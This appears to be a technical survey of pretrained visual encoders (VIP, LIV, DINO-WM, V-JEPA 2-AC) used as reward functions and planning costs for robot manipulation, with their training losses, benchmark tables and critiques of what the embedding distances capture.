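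The "time" here is also the time people took, including any pauses. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, point out that a hesitation or interruption lowers the value of every frame before it. With VIP's discount, the target distance for a frame 30 steps from the goal is 22.7. If the person then stops for 20 frames before finishing, the target rises to 31.8, although the remaining task is the same.

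The loss also doesn't guarantee these distances. If the first frame of a clip is one step from the goal, the Bellman equation gives it a distance d of 1. But the clip's loss, taken alone, is 0.02d + 1 − d, or 1 − 0.98d, which keeps falling as d grows beyond 1. The other clips in a batch and a small regularisation penalty also affect the learned distances, but nothing in the loss specifically favours a distance of 1.

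In *Value Implicit Pretraining does not learn representations suitable for Reinforcement Learning*, Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, including Amy Zhang, one of VIP's creators, trace the problem to VIP's derivation. In the dual problem, V must be found by minimisation, and the solution depends on the encoder. VIP instead assumes that V is a negative distance, which removes this minimisation and can change the answer. Their counterexample has two states and two actions, one that stays put and one that switches state. A distance of 1 between the states would represent the correct values exactly, but minimising VIP's loss gives different values.

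They also trained VIP on recordings of four simulated walking and running robots. With straight-line distance as the value, the encoder collapsed on most of the tasks. They did not retrain VIP on Ego4D, but they suspect it works there because the clips show people acting competently, which makes time order alone a good guide to progress. This criticism undermines the claim that VIP learns the optimal value function, but only tests on robot tasks can show whether the released encoder gives useful rewards.

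### Planning and learning in a simulated kitchen

Ma and colleagues ran their main reward tests in a simulated kitchen, where an arm had to move objects such as a sliding door into the position shown in a goal image. They used 12 tasks, 3 camera views and 3 random seeds, or 108 runs per encoder. In the easy version, the arm started close to the object and had 50 steps. In the hard version, it started above the edge of the stove and had 100 steps. The encoders had no further training on kitchen images.

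In the planning test, an MPPI planner sampled 32 action sequences at a time, each 12 steps long, and ran them in the simulator. Errors in a learned world model therefore could not cause bad plans. Because VIP's rewards add up to the total decrease in distance to the goal embedding, the planner in effect chose the sequence that ended nearest to it.

With VIP, the planner solved about 30 per cent of the tasks. The other encoders, including R3M and CLIP, did substantially worse in both versions, and only VIP made much progress on the hard one. Planning with VIP brought the robot and the objects closer to their goal positions on average, whereas several other encoders left the robot further from its goal pose than when it started. Larger search budgets widened VIP's lead and made some of the other encoders do worse.

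In the reinforcement learning test, the frozen encoder supplied both the reward and the policy's input. VIP reached a success rate of about 40 per cent, counting the best result so far in each run. Ma and colleagues then kept VIP's embeddings as the input but replaced the distance reward with a sparse one, given only for completing the task, and the policy solved no tasks. The sparse reward failed even when the policy received the simulator's exact state, so the difficulty was finding a first success rather than seeing the scene. VIP's distance gave the robot enough guidance to find one. This comparison does not measure how often the distance rewarded the wrong behaviour.

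VIP was far better than R3M at supplying rewards, although the two were about equally useful as inputs to a trained policy. When Ma and colleagues used the encoders for imitation on 12 simulated tasks, policies succeeded 55.9 per cent of the time with R3M and 53.6 per cent with VIP. Better features therefore do not explain VIP's advantage, and an engineer choosing an encoder for rewards cannot rely on its imitation results.

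Ma and colleagues also trained an encoder on the same data with a loss that squares the error in d = 1 + γd′, which trains the distance to match discounted time more directly than VIP's loss does. It beat all the earlier encoders on the easy tasks but was far less effective than VIP on the hard ones. They attribute VIP's advantage to the part of its loss that pulls the start of a clip towards the goal, which the squared error lacks. Whatever the reason, training for accurate timing of each step was not enough to match VIP, whose loss enforces that timing less strictly.

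### Smooth curves and hand-written rewards

Ma and colleagues attribute VIP's success to smoothness. To measure it, they encode each frame of a video and plot its distance to the last frame. On a video of a completed task, the curve should fall steadily. A step where it rises is a bump, and the VIP reward for that step is negative. Bumps can trap a planner that looks only a few steps ahead, because its score has to drop before it can improve.

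On 50-frame recordings of a real arm, the share of steps with a bump was as follows:

| Encoder | Share of steps moving away from the goal |
|---|---|
| VIP | 24% |
| R3M | 32% |
| ResNet-50 trained to classify photographs | 37% |
| MoCo | 38% |
| CLIP | 44% |

VIP had never trained on robot video, so some of its smoothness carried over from human hands to a robot arm. But at a rate of 24 per cent, about 12 of the 49 steps in a typical recording would still earn a negative reward. The size of the rewards also matters. VIP's rewards clustered around small positive values, and it gave almost none of the extreme positive or negative rewards that R3M sometimes gave.

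The researchers also compared the VIP reward with a hand-written one that uses the simulator's exact measurements. They plotted one reward against the other for each step the planner took on the easy kitchen tasks. The strongest relationship had an R² of 0.95, meaning that a straight-line fit to one reward accounted for 95% of the variation in the other. The two rewards were highly correlated from at least one camera view on 8 of the 12 tasks.

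There are reasons to read these figures cautiously. Counting a task if any one of three views does well is generous, because someone setting up a new task would not know which view to choose. The hand-written reward also includes the robot's pose and a bonus for approaching the object, so an encoder that mainly tracked the arm could correlate well with it. The steps also came from plans selected using VIP's own reward. Ma and colleagues report that the agreement was much greater on runs that completed the task. They also found local minima where the two rewards disagreed, though these were worse for R3M.

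### Why success videos say little about failures

In a successful recording of an arm lifting a block, the arm nears its final pose and the block nears its final height as the clip nears its end. An encoder that tracks any one of these could produce a smooth curve.

Suppose an encoder outputs only the arm's position, from 0 at the start to 1 in the pose shown in the goal photo. On a video of a successful lift, the distance to the goal falls steadily from 1 to 0. If the arm makes the same movement but the gripper closes on nothing, the curve is identical. The encoder would pass the smoothness test and still give full reward to the failed lift.

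R3M and VIP may fail to register whether a hand is holding an object, because their training data rarely requires it. Both learn by contrasting frames from a clip with other frames from the same clip or from unrelated videos. An unrelated video usually shows a different room with different objects, so the encoder can often tell it apart without noticing the hand's grip. The encoder would have to notice the grip if it were comparing clips of the same movement in the same kitchen, where the object is carried in one and left behind in the other, but collections of everyday human video contain few such pairs.

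Verghese and Atkeson examined VIP's rewards on a real robot opening a microwave. The rewards correctly identified a successful attempt. In a failed attempt, the gripper missed the handle and the arm pulled back as if opening the door. VIP gave this motion some positive reward, although the door never moved. A value function trained on VIP's rewards also failed to identify when the attempt went wrong.

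Training on the task itself does not necessarily help. *TimeRewarder* (2025) applied VIP's training method to 100 expert demonstrations, which removes the gap between human and robot video, but the resulting distances still did not clearly separate successful attempts from failed ones. *TimeRewarder* attributes this partly to VIP's reliance on a predefined goal image, because the embeddings become less informative when the camera view is far from the goal. It also argues that any reward model trained only on successes may overrate failures or underrate successes once a robot starts exploring, because exploration produces movements that were not in the training data.

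On a cloth-folding task, *RARM* (2026) found that a failed attempt collected 82 per cent as much VIP reward as a successful one. The comparison used a single pair of attempts, so the exact figure means little. Three newer reward models, all built on large vision-language models, did no better, giving the failure between 84 and 97 per cent of the reward for success. *RARM*'s own model, which compares an attempt with a reference video and lowers its reward when the match is uncertain, gave the failure 50 per cent.

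The usual way of scoring such models, value-order correlation, can hide these errors. It measures how well a model's scores rank the frames of an expert video in time order, and is similar to VIP's smoothness test. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that it misses failures in how a task is carried out. They instead compared three recent reward models, not including VIP, with human judgements of real robot attempts. For pairs of attempts at picking up and placing an object, the models' scores matched people's choice of the better attempt 72 to 77 per cent of the time. For tool use, they matched 52 to 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

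Planning requires more of a distance than recognising failed attempts, because a planner has to compare many short action sequences, most of which appear in no demonstration. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that the distance to a goal can fall along an expert's recording but still not rank the expert's next few actions above random ones when a learned world model predicts the outcomes. With distant goals, planning also failed when exact dynamics replaced the learned model, so prediction errors were not the only cause.

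## LIV: goals given in words

LIV (Language-Image Value learning), the successor to VIP, lets the user give the goal as a typed instruction, such as "close the fridge", instead of a photograph of the finished task, which usually requires someone to complete the task first. LIV places images and sentences in one embedding space, so the similarity between a camera image and the instruction can supply the reward.

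### One space for images and sentences

LIV has two encoders. The image encoder φ works as before, and a language encoder ψ turns a sentence into a list of numbers of the same length. Ma and colleagues compare the two lists by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If c(o, l) is the cosine similarity between image o and instruction l, the score is

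S(o; l) = c(o, l) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.98, S ranges from −50 to 50. When each step counts as −1, true values lie between −50 and 0, so S can represent all of them. An image compared with itself scores 50 instead of 0, but the reward for a step is the change in S, so a fixed offset does not affect it.

The training loss has two terms. One is VIP's loss for image goals, with the last frame of a clip as the goal and the scaled cosine in place of negative distance. The other, a contrastive term, ties that last frame, g, to the clip's written description, l:

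−log [e^(c(g, l)) / mean of e^(c(g′, l))],

where g′ stands for each last frame in the training batch, including g. Suppose a batch has three clips. If the description has a similarity of 0.6 with its own last frame and 0.1 with the other two, the loss is −0.30. If it is equally similar to all three, the loss is 0. CLIP's own training loss has this form.

### Videos of a single repeated frame

Ma and colleagues began with a different loss, which applied VIP twice: once with the last frame as the goal and once with the description as the goal. Nothing in it explicitly pulls the sentence "close the fridge" towards a picture of a closed fridge. They proved, however, that the language half does this when a video consists of one frame repeated. The language half is

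(1 − γ) E[−S(o₀; l)] + log E[exp(S(o; l) + 1 − γS(o′; l))].

If every frame in a clip is g, the first part becomes −c(g, l), because the factor 1 − γ cancels. In the second part, o and o′ are now the same frame, g′, so the exponent becomes 1 + (1 − γ)S(g′; l), or 1 + c(g′, l). Taking the 1 outside the logarithm leaves

−c(g, l) + log E[e^(c(g′, l))] + 1,

which is the contrastive loss plus a constant.

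Repeating the last frame of an ordinary clip produces such a video, so CLIP-style matching is a special case of the language version of VIP. Ma and colleagues conclude that CLIP's weights are a natural starting point for LIV, and that the simpler contrastive term can replace the language half of the objective, weighted equally with the image half and without tuning. The proposition does not prove that this combination is best, and Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) got better results from a simpler ranking loss in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*.

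The proposition also covers only still videos. In a real clip the frames differ, and the contrastive term uses only the last one, so the two-term loss doesn't order the earlier frames relative to the sentence. In an invented example with two-number embeddings, the last frame is (1, 0), the sentence is (0.6, 0.8) and a frame from the middle of the clip is (0.8, 0.6). The middle frame has a similarity of 0.8 with the last frame, so with an image goal it correctly counts as unfinished. But its similarity with the sentence is 0.96, compared with 0.6 for the last frame, so a robot following the sentence would get a higher reward by stopping halfway.

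*DecisionNCE* (2024) raises a related objection, that a single still frame cannot fully describe a behaviour. Ma and colleagues partly avoid this problem in pretraining, where they restore the language half of VIP because it gave better models in early experiments, but they leave it out when fine-tuning.

### Training and cost curves

Pretraining started from CLIP's weights, with a ResNet-50 as the image encoder. The data came from EpicKitchen, a collection of first-person videos of people working in their kitchens, with no robot footage. It has about 90,000 clips, 20 million frames and 20,000 different descriptions.

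Ma and colleagues then plotted the cost, the negative of the similarity to the goal, for each frame of videos the model had not seen. Two showed people opening a cabinet and a microwave, and two showed robots closing a fridge and putting a hat on a bottle. The cost broadly fell as each task progressed, whether the goal was the video's last frame or the instruction, but it fell less smoothly for the instruction. CLIP's curves were much noisier.

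In the hat video, both curves rise in the middle, where the robot lifts the hat higher than necessary. Ma and colleagues interpret this bump as a sign that the cost reflects wasted movement. But lifting the hat too high also moves the hat and the arm away from where they finish, so an encoder that tracked only their positions could produce the same bump for the image goal.

Uncut videos of opposite actions are better evidence. In one, a robot opens a fridge and then closes it. The last frame shows the fridge closed, but the instruction describes opening it, which the robot finishes doing in the middle of the video. The curves for these two goals moved in opposite directions, so they depended on the state of the fridge and not just on how much time had passed.

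The appendix to the LIV paper also shows robot videos in which the instruction cost fails to track progress. Ma and colleagues suggest this may be because the network is too small and the camera angles, robots and commands are unlike those in training. They found the same weakness in their own tests. When a real arm put toy fruit into containers, the image-goal curves were reasonable but the instruction curves were not useful. In a simulated kitchen, the two kinds of curve were far apart.

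A larger test suggests that the instruction curves that fell were better than is typical for LIV. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, took 20 recordings from each of 50 robot datasets and measured how well LIV's scores put the frames in time order. The order was random when the goal was an instruction. It was much better when the goal was the last frame, but they note that this is an easier problem, because an encoder that captures only visual similarity can produce rising scores. Some of the recordings were poor demonstrations, which would lower any model's result. Even so, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general vision-language model, did much better than LIV on the same recordings when both were given instructions.

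### Planning from an instruction

The main test of LIV as a reward used it to choose actions in two simulators, with the goal given only in words. In FrankaKitchen, an arm had to open a microwave, slide a cabinet, open a door, turn on a stove or switch on a light. An MPPI planner tried 128 action sequences of 50 steps in the simulator itself, so there were no prediction errors. The search also started from a fixed movement that brought the gripper close to the right object. In MetaWorld, the six instructions involved a drawer, a tap and two mugs. A cross-entropy planner tried 200 sequences of 20 steps in a learned video-prediction model. Both planners judged each sequence only by its last image.

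Ma and colleagues tested each model both as downloaded and after fine-tuning on simulator data. The kitchen data were 50 demonstrations of each of the five test tasks. The MetaWorld data were a million steps of random movement, with descriptions generated from what had moved.

They also compared LIV with two rewards that don't use embedding distance. LOREL is a classifier that takes the first image, the current image and the instruction, and estimates whether the change between the images completes the instruction. It trains on data from the simulator in both of its versions. For R3M, they used the language-scoring network from its pretraining, which works in a similar way. The success rates, in per cent, were:

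| Reward model | FrankaKitchen | MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| LIV, pretrained | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| LIV, fine-tuned with the LIV loss | 20.0 | 55.2 |
| CLIP, pretrained | 0 | 18.2 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with the LIV loss | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with the CLIP loss | 3.2 | 30.7 |
| LOREL | 9.6 | 47.9 |
| LOREL, starting from R3M's weights | 16.8 | 47.5 |
| R3M, pretrained | 8.8* | 18.3 |
| R3M, fine-tuned with the R3M loss | 16.1 | 43.9 |

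Fine-tuned LIV had the highest average in both simulators, but its lead in the kitchen was small. LIV averaged 20.0 there and LOREL averaged 16.8, with reported uncertainties of 4.5 and 3.8 points.

The asterisk marks pretrained R3M's result in the kitchen test, which is far better than pretrained LIV's but is not evidence that R3M follows instructions better. When Ma and colleagues replaced the instructions with random ones, R3M's success rate rose from 8.8 to 12.1 per cent. Its scoring network had learned to give higher scores to frames further apart in time, which usually look more different, so it scored highly any action that visibly changed the scene. In this test, the gripper started next to the right object, so the most likely visible change was probably the one the task required. In MetaWorld, where even random actions move objects, R3M did about as badly as CLIP.

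Random instructions reduced the success rates of fine-tuned LIV, from 20.0 per cent, and both versions of LOREL to zero, so these models depended on the words. Pretrained LIV's rate went from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent, which gives no evidence that it used the kitchen instructions. Ma and colleagues ran this check only in the kitchen, so it is unclear how much of pretrained LIV's 29.7 per cent success rate in MetaWorld depended on the instructions.

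When the MetaWorld planner ran three rounds of search instead of one, pretrained LIV improved from 29.7 to 34 per cent and fine-tuned LIV from 55.2 to 57.8, while pretrained CLIP fell from 18.2 to 14.7. Three rounds is still few compared with the 30 that LeWorldModel uses.

### Falling curves and failed plans

Pretrained LIV gave falling curves on some robot videos but almost no successful plans in the kitchen. The different settings partly explain this. The best curves came from real videos, whereas the planner used simulated images and instructions, where pretrained LIV's curves were already poor.

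The small search may also partly explain pretrained LIV's low success rate, since 128 sequences of 50 steps may include no successful one. But it cannot be the whole explanation. With the same planner and starting movement, fine-tuned LIV succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and R3M succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time while following the wrong instructions. The planner could therefore find successful sequences more often than it selected them with pretrained LIV.

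After fine-tuning, the curves on kitchen demonstrations were almost ideal. The cost fell nearly in a straight line, and the image and instruction curves ended close together. Four out of five plans still failed, even though the planner had exact dynamics and the gripper started near the object. The curves came from the same successful demonstrations that Ma and colleagues had used for fine-tuning, whereas the planner had to rank sequences that mostly failed.

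The order of the intermediate frames still seems to matter. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained LIV with the CLIP loss instead, the embeddings of the last frame and the instruction nearly coincided, but the scores of earlier frames were uneven. They give no planning result for that model, but when training started from CLIP's weights, the CLIP loss led to success in 3.2 per cent of kitchen trials and the LIV loss in 15.2 per cent. Few of the sequences a planner samples end exactly at the goal, so even a planner that scores only the last image of each sequence has to compare partly finished states.

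Pretrained LIV was much more useful as an input to a policy than as a reward. Policies trained by imitation with its frozen encoders succeeded 29.3 per cent of the time in the kitchen. These policies learned from demonstrations and also received the robot's joint readings, so their success rate is not directly comparable with the 1.3 per cent. Still, as with R3M, being a good policy input did not make LIV a good reward.

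*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between pretrained and fine-tuned LIV, also when planning with exact dynamics and goals given in words. In OGBench Scene, where a simulated arm handles a drawer, a window and a cube, the success rate rose from 12.5 to 48.8 per cent after fine-tuning on expert recordings. In a grid game with goals such as "reach the left of the dragon", it rose from 8.8 to 52.6 per cent. The robot result is more relevant because a grid game looks nothing like kitchen video.

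Reinforcement learning with pretrained LIV has also gone badly. In *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), adding LIV's reward to a reward for task success lowered the average success rate on ten MetaWorld tasks from 37 to 28 per cent.

### Frozen but no longer zero-shot

Fine-tuned LIV is still a frozen encoder, because its weights stay fixed once planning or policy training starts, but its use is no longer zero-shot. The 20.0 and 55.2 per cent figures come from a model trained on data from the same robot and scene, including the test tasks, so they do not show how well it would do in another kitchen.

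This makes LIV less convenient than downloading a network and typing a goal, because someone must first record the robot and describe what it does. *FLIP* (2024), which uses LIV to score predicted video frames, treats fine-tuning as necessary for new tasks. Fine-tuning may need little data. In imitation tests in the kitchen, fine-tuning CLIP with the LIV loss on ten demonstrations per task raised success from 7.3 to 22.0 per cent, but Ma and colleagues did not repeat the planning test with so little data.

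Another option is to keep the image encoder frozen and learn only how to turn sentences into goals. Barbeau and colleagues do this in LAGO, using the general-purpose image encoder DINOv2. A second network takes the current image's embedding and the instruction and predicts the embeddings of later stages of the task, which the planner uses as targets. LAGO succeeded in 97.0 per cent of trials in the grid game and 55.3 per cent in OGBench Scene, although it planned with a learned world model while LIV had exact dynamics. LAGO also needs data from the target setting, because the second network was trained on 10,000 expert recordings with written instructions.

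## DINO-WM: planning toward frozen image features

DINO-WM plans with DINOv2, an encoder trained on still photographs without labels. VIP was trained on video to make distance reflect the time left before a goal. DINOv2 was not trained this way, so there is no obvious reason why a shorter distance between its embeddings should mean more progress on a task, but Zhou and colleagues still use this distance to guide a planner. DINO-WM also keeps patch features, a separate embedding for each small square of the image, and its world model predicts how those features will change when the robot acts.

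### Predicting patch features

DINO-WM resizes each camera image to 196 by 196 pixels, and DINOv2 divides it into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. DINOv2 represents each patch with 384 numbers, so the full embedding has 75,264 numbers. The patches stay in order, so the first 384 numbers always describe the top-left patch and the next 384 describe the patch beside it.

The world model's trainable part, the transition model, predicts the patch features of a later frame. It is a transformer with about 19 million weights that takes in the features of up to three recent frames and the actions taken. A small network turns each action into ten numbers, which DINO-WM attaches to the features of every patch. DINO-WM also attaches the robot's own position (proprioception) when it is available.

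Zhou and colleagues train the transition model on recorded movements, without rewards or goals. The loss for each prediction is

L = ‖p(z, a) − φ(o′)‖²,

where z stands for the features of the recent frames, a for the actions, p for the transition model and φ(o′) for the DINOv2 features of the frame that actually followed. Training adjusts only p and the small networks that encode actions and proprioception.

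The targets cannot collapse because p is trained to match features from φ, which is fixed. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a research platform that includes a version of DINO-WM, also credits the frozen encoder with avoiding collapse.

Freezing the encoder still leaves some shortcuts open to p. Neighbouring frames look so alike that p could get a low loss by returning its input unchanged. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained it to predict five steps ahead in four of the six test environments. They also had to hide later frames from the transformer, which processes several frames at once during training. On a block-pushing task, a model with a three-frame history succeeded in 92 per cent of trials with this restriction and 8 per cent without it, because the unrestricted model had learned to rely on later frames, which are not available during planning.

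### Planning toward the goal's features

To plan, DINO-WM encodes the current image and the goal image, then searches with the cross-entropy method. For each candidate sequence of T actions, the transition model predicts the features after the first action, uses that prediction to predict the features after the second, and continues to the end. The latent cost is

C = ‖ẑ − φ(g)‖²,

where ẑ is the last prediction and g is the goal image. Each predicted patch is therefore compared with the patch in the same place in the goal image. After the search, the robot carries out the first few actions of the plan before planning again.

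Computing one plan took 53 seconds, with 10 rounds of 100 candidates each. That is slow for a robot, but a simulator can be slower. Simulating one step of a soft material took 3 seconds, while the transition model made 32 one-step predictions in 0.014 seconds.

A separate decoder can turn the model's predicted features back into pictures for people to inspect, but planning does not use it. When Zhou and colleagues also used the decoder's errors to train the transition model, success on the block-pushing task fell from 92 to 80 per cent.

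### Results in six simulated environments

Two of the environments involve navigation. In Maze, a force moves a ball to a goal, and in Wall, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. In Reach, a two-joint arm must match the whole pose in the goal image, including its tip. In PushT, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block, and both must finish in the right place. In the last two environments, a simulated robot arm rearranges a rope or gathers about a hundred particles into a square.

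Zhou and colleagues compared DINO-WM with DreamerV3, IRIS and TD-MPC2, three world models that learn their own embeddings from the recorded movements. They trained all three without reward signals. The first four rows below give success rates over 50 trials. The last two give the Chamfer distance over 10 trials. This measures how far the material's final shape is from the target shape, so lower is better.

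| Environment | DINO-WM | DreamerV3 | IRIS | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 98% | 100% | 74% | 0% |
| Wall | 96% | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| Reach | 92% | 64% | 18% | 0% |
| PushT | 90% | 30% | 32% | 0% |
| Rope (distance) | 0.41 | 2.49 | 1.11 | 2.52 |
| Granular (distance) | 0.26 | 1.05 | 0.37 | 1.21 |

DreamerV3 did as well as DINO-WM on the two navigation tasks but much worse on PushT. DINO-WM's success rate dropped to 34 per cent on block shapes it had not trained on.

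The lack of rewards explains much of TD-MPC2's failure, because it normally uses them to shape its embeddings. With rewards, TD-MPC2 trained on frozen DINOv2 features succeeded 99 per cent of the time in the simulated house it had trained in, according to *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026). The comparison by Zhou and colleagues therefore applies to planning without rewards, where the goal image is the only description of the task. DINO-WM also benefited from an encoder pretrained on a large collection of photographs, whereas the other models had to learn visual features from the recordings alone.

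DINO-WM's performance depends heavily on those recordings. The PushT data came from 18,500 replays of expert trajectories with noise added, so the model had seen plenty of competent pushing, although it never received an expert's solution to a test problem. Its success rate rose from 8 per cent with 200 trajectories to 48 per cent with 1,000 and 88 per cent with 10,000. With a frozen encoder, the user doesn't have to collect data to learn what a block looks like, but the transition model still needs data to learn how the block moves.

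Later tests gave lower success rates. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, retrained DINO-WM and measured 82 per cent on Maze, 64 per cent on Wall and 66 per cent on PushT. Differences in test problems and planner settings may explain part of the drop. The 90 per cent figure for PushT is therefore best used to compare DINO-WM with other models in the same table, not to predict the success rate of a new installation.

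### Patch features and single vectors

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the choice of encoder matters. They kept the general design but replaced the patch features with a single vector for the whole image, taken from DINOv2, R3M or a ResNet-18 trained to classify photographs. They used a separate transition model for each encoder.

| Features | Maze | Wall | Reach | PushT | Rope (distance) | Granular (distance) |
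|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patches | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| DINOv2 single vector | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| R3M | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-18 | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% | 1.08 | 0.90 |

The first two rows are the most informative comparison because both sets of features come from the same pretrained network, so better pretraining data cannot explain why one succeeded about twice as often on PushT. R3M was trained on human video, but it had one fewer success in 50 PushT trials than DINOv2's single vector.

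Representing an image as a single vector can discard the positions of objects. Suppose an image has four patches, and a patch's feature is 1 if it contains the block and 0 if it doesn't. The goal image has the block in the second patch, which gives (0, 1, 0, 0). If the block is now in the first patch, the features are (1, 0, 0, 0) and the squared distance to the goal is 2. Averaging the four features gives 0.25 for both images, so the distance becomes 0 and the planner can't reduce it by moving the block.

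ResNet-18 ends with an average of this kind, as does the version of R3M in this test. DINOv2's single vector is a learned summary of the image, and its training may not have required it to record exact positions. All three vectors keep some information about position, because features also depend on their surroundings and can reveal where in the frame they came from. All three were good enough for Maze, where only the ball moves.

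The same example shows a weakness of patch features. If the block were in the third or fourth patch, the squared distance would still be 2, so the cost would not fall until the block reached its goal patch. DINOv2's patch features contain some information about neighbouring patches, which should make the cost change less abruptly. Even so, *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* found that with both DINOv2 and I-JEPA, the cost can favour a position on the wrong side of a wall.

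### Better predictions or a better distance?

The encoder swap cannot show why patch features won, because it changes both the features the transition model predicts and the space in which the planner measures distance. R3M's features might be harder to predict, or they might be easy to predict but give a poor ranking of outcomes. The patch features also contain 196 times as many numbers as DINOv2's single vector.

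On PushT, pictures decoded from predicted patch features were much closer to the real future frames than pictures decoded from any predicted single-vector embedding. But a blurred or misplaced block in a decoded picture could mean either that the transition model predicted badly or that the embedding never contained the block's exact position.

One way to separate the two causes is to execute each candidate sequence, encode the resulting image and measure its real distance to the goal, which removes prediction error. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, using Terver and colleagues' retrained version of DINO-WM. In each of 144 episodes, they executed the 64 candidates from the last round of a small search. They then measured how much worse the lowest-cost candidate was than the best one, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best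 and 1 means doing no better than chance.

On Maze, the score (lower is better) was 0.59 with predicted features and 0.08 with real ones, so most of the bad choices came from prediction errors. On PushT, using real features only improved the score from 0.57 to 0.51. Even with perfect predictions, the planner would still have chosen poorly among those pushes, because the distance itself ranked them badly. Wall was closer to PushT, with scores of 0.50 for predicted features and 0.42 for real ones.

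These candidates had already been selected over several rounds using the same cost, so they were hard to distinguish by that cost. Prediction mattered more in another test, which used scripted pushes and a planner with the same encoder but a different transition model. In that test, replacing predicted features with real ones raised how often the planner ranked the best push first from 2.4 to 20.7 per cent of cases, compared with 5.8 per cent expected by chance.

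Zhang and Li's control therefore reveals faults in both parts of DINO-WM, and their relative size depends on the task and the candidates. Running the same control with R3M and with DINOv2's single vector would show how much of their disadvantage comes from distance alone.

Replanning makes success rates even harder to interpret as a measure of the encoder, because the planner can recover from a bad choice before it causes the trial to fail. When Zhou and colleagues had the robot carry out its first plan without looking again, success fell from 98 to 80 per cent on Maze and from 96 to 74 per cent on Wall.

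### V-JEPA 2-AC: frozen video features on real arms

DINO-WM's tests were all in simulation. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar design to real robot arms, using an encoder pretrained on more than a million hours of internet video. During pretraining, the encoder and a predictor learn together to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of a video. The target embeddings come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which helps prevent collapse.

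After pretraining, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new transition model, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict the effects of a robot's actions. The model has about 300 million weights and learned from less than 62 hours of recordings in Droid, a dataset of people controlling one type of robot arm. The recordings included failures, and training used no task or success labels. The encoder represents each frame as 256 patches of 1,408 numbers, or 360,448 numbers in all.

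V-JEPA 2-AC uses the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two embeddings, where DINO-WM squares the differences. Its training loss has two parts:

L = ‖p(z, s, a) − φ(o′)‖₁ + ‖ẑ₂ − φ(o″)‖₁.

Here s is the position, orientation and opening of the gripper, and ẑ₂ is a prediction two steps ahead, made by feeding the model's first prediction back into it. The second part trains the model to handle its own prediction errors, as it must during planning. The planner then minimises ‖ẑ − φ(g)‖₁ with the cross-entropy method.

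Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, using one camera and no further training. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained by imitation on over a million robot trajectories, which they fine-tuned on Droid to accept goal images. Each figure below averages 10 trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
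| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move a held box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Planning with frozen features can therefore control a real arm well enough to handle objects, but the success rates are uncertain because each task had only 20 trials. The system placed the box in 65 per cent of trials but grasped it in only 25 per cent when grasping was the whole task, although placing a box requires grasping it first. The comparison with Octo also provides little evidence about the distance measure, because Octo differs from V-JEPA 2-AC in its data and training and has no planner.

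Because a picture of the finished state was not enough for the pick-and-place tasks, the user supplied three images, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. The intermediate images steer the arm towards a grasp that a planner with only the final image might skip. But the planner changes goals after a fixed number of steps, so it would move on even if the gripper had failed to grasp the object.

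For one reaching task, Assran and colleagues plotted the planning cost of different single movements. The cost changed smoothly and was lowest for a movement in the right direction but about half the correct length. Moving too short a distance does little harm if the robot looks again after each movement. In three reaching tests, the gripper ended up less than 4 centimetres from its goal.

The researchers also planned with Cosmos, a video-generation model, using distances between its own embeddings. Cosmos reached the target position in 80 per cent of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. It took 4 minutes to choose each action with 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800. The larger search may account for part of V-JEPA 2-AC's advantage, but predicting embeddings instead of video has a clear practical benefit.

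### Comparing encoders for planners

Researchers have since used planning to evaluate encoders, a practice that *LaLa-World* (2026) traces to V-JEPA 2. In the most direct comparison, Terver and colleagues trained transition models on four frozen encoders of the same size: DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2. The DINO encoders had a clear advantage, although they had learned from still images and the V-JEPA encoders from video.

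Terver and colleagues suggest that DINO features separate objects more sharply than V-JEPA features, which spread an object over more patches. With DINO, only a few patches change when an object moves, which makes the movement easier to predict. This explanation concerns prediction, but the distance changed along with the encoder, as it did in the swap by Zhou and colleagues, and could also be responsible. The test also may not have suited the video encoders, because it gave them each frame twice, as a two-frame video with no motion. Terver and colleagues used this method because it worked better than the other ways of encoding frames they tried.

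No single DINO encoder was best in every environment. DINOv3 clearly beat DINOv2 only on real robot video and in a realistic simulated kitchen, and it did worse on Maze and Wall. Larger encoders helped on real video but not in the simpler simulations. An engineer therefore cannot rely on results from a simple simulator to choose an encoder for a real robot.

Squared distance consistently beat L1 distance as a planning cost, possibly because squaring gives more weight to large differences in a few places. Four differences of 1 and a single difference of 4 have the same L1 distance, but their squared distances are 4 and 16. A small object in the wrong place may therefore stand out more under squared distance. However, the transition models in this study were trained to minimise squared error, so the result may not apply to V-JEPA 2-AC, which was trained with L1.

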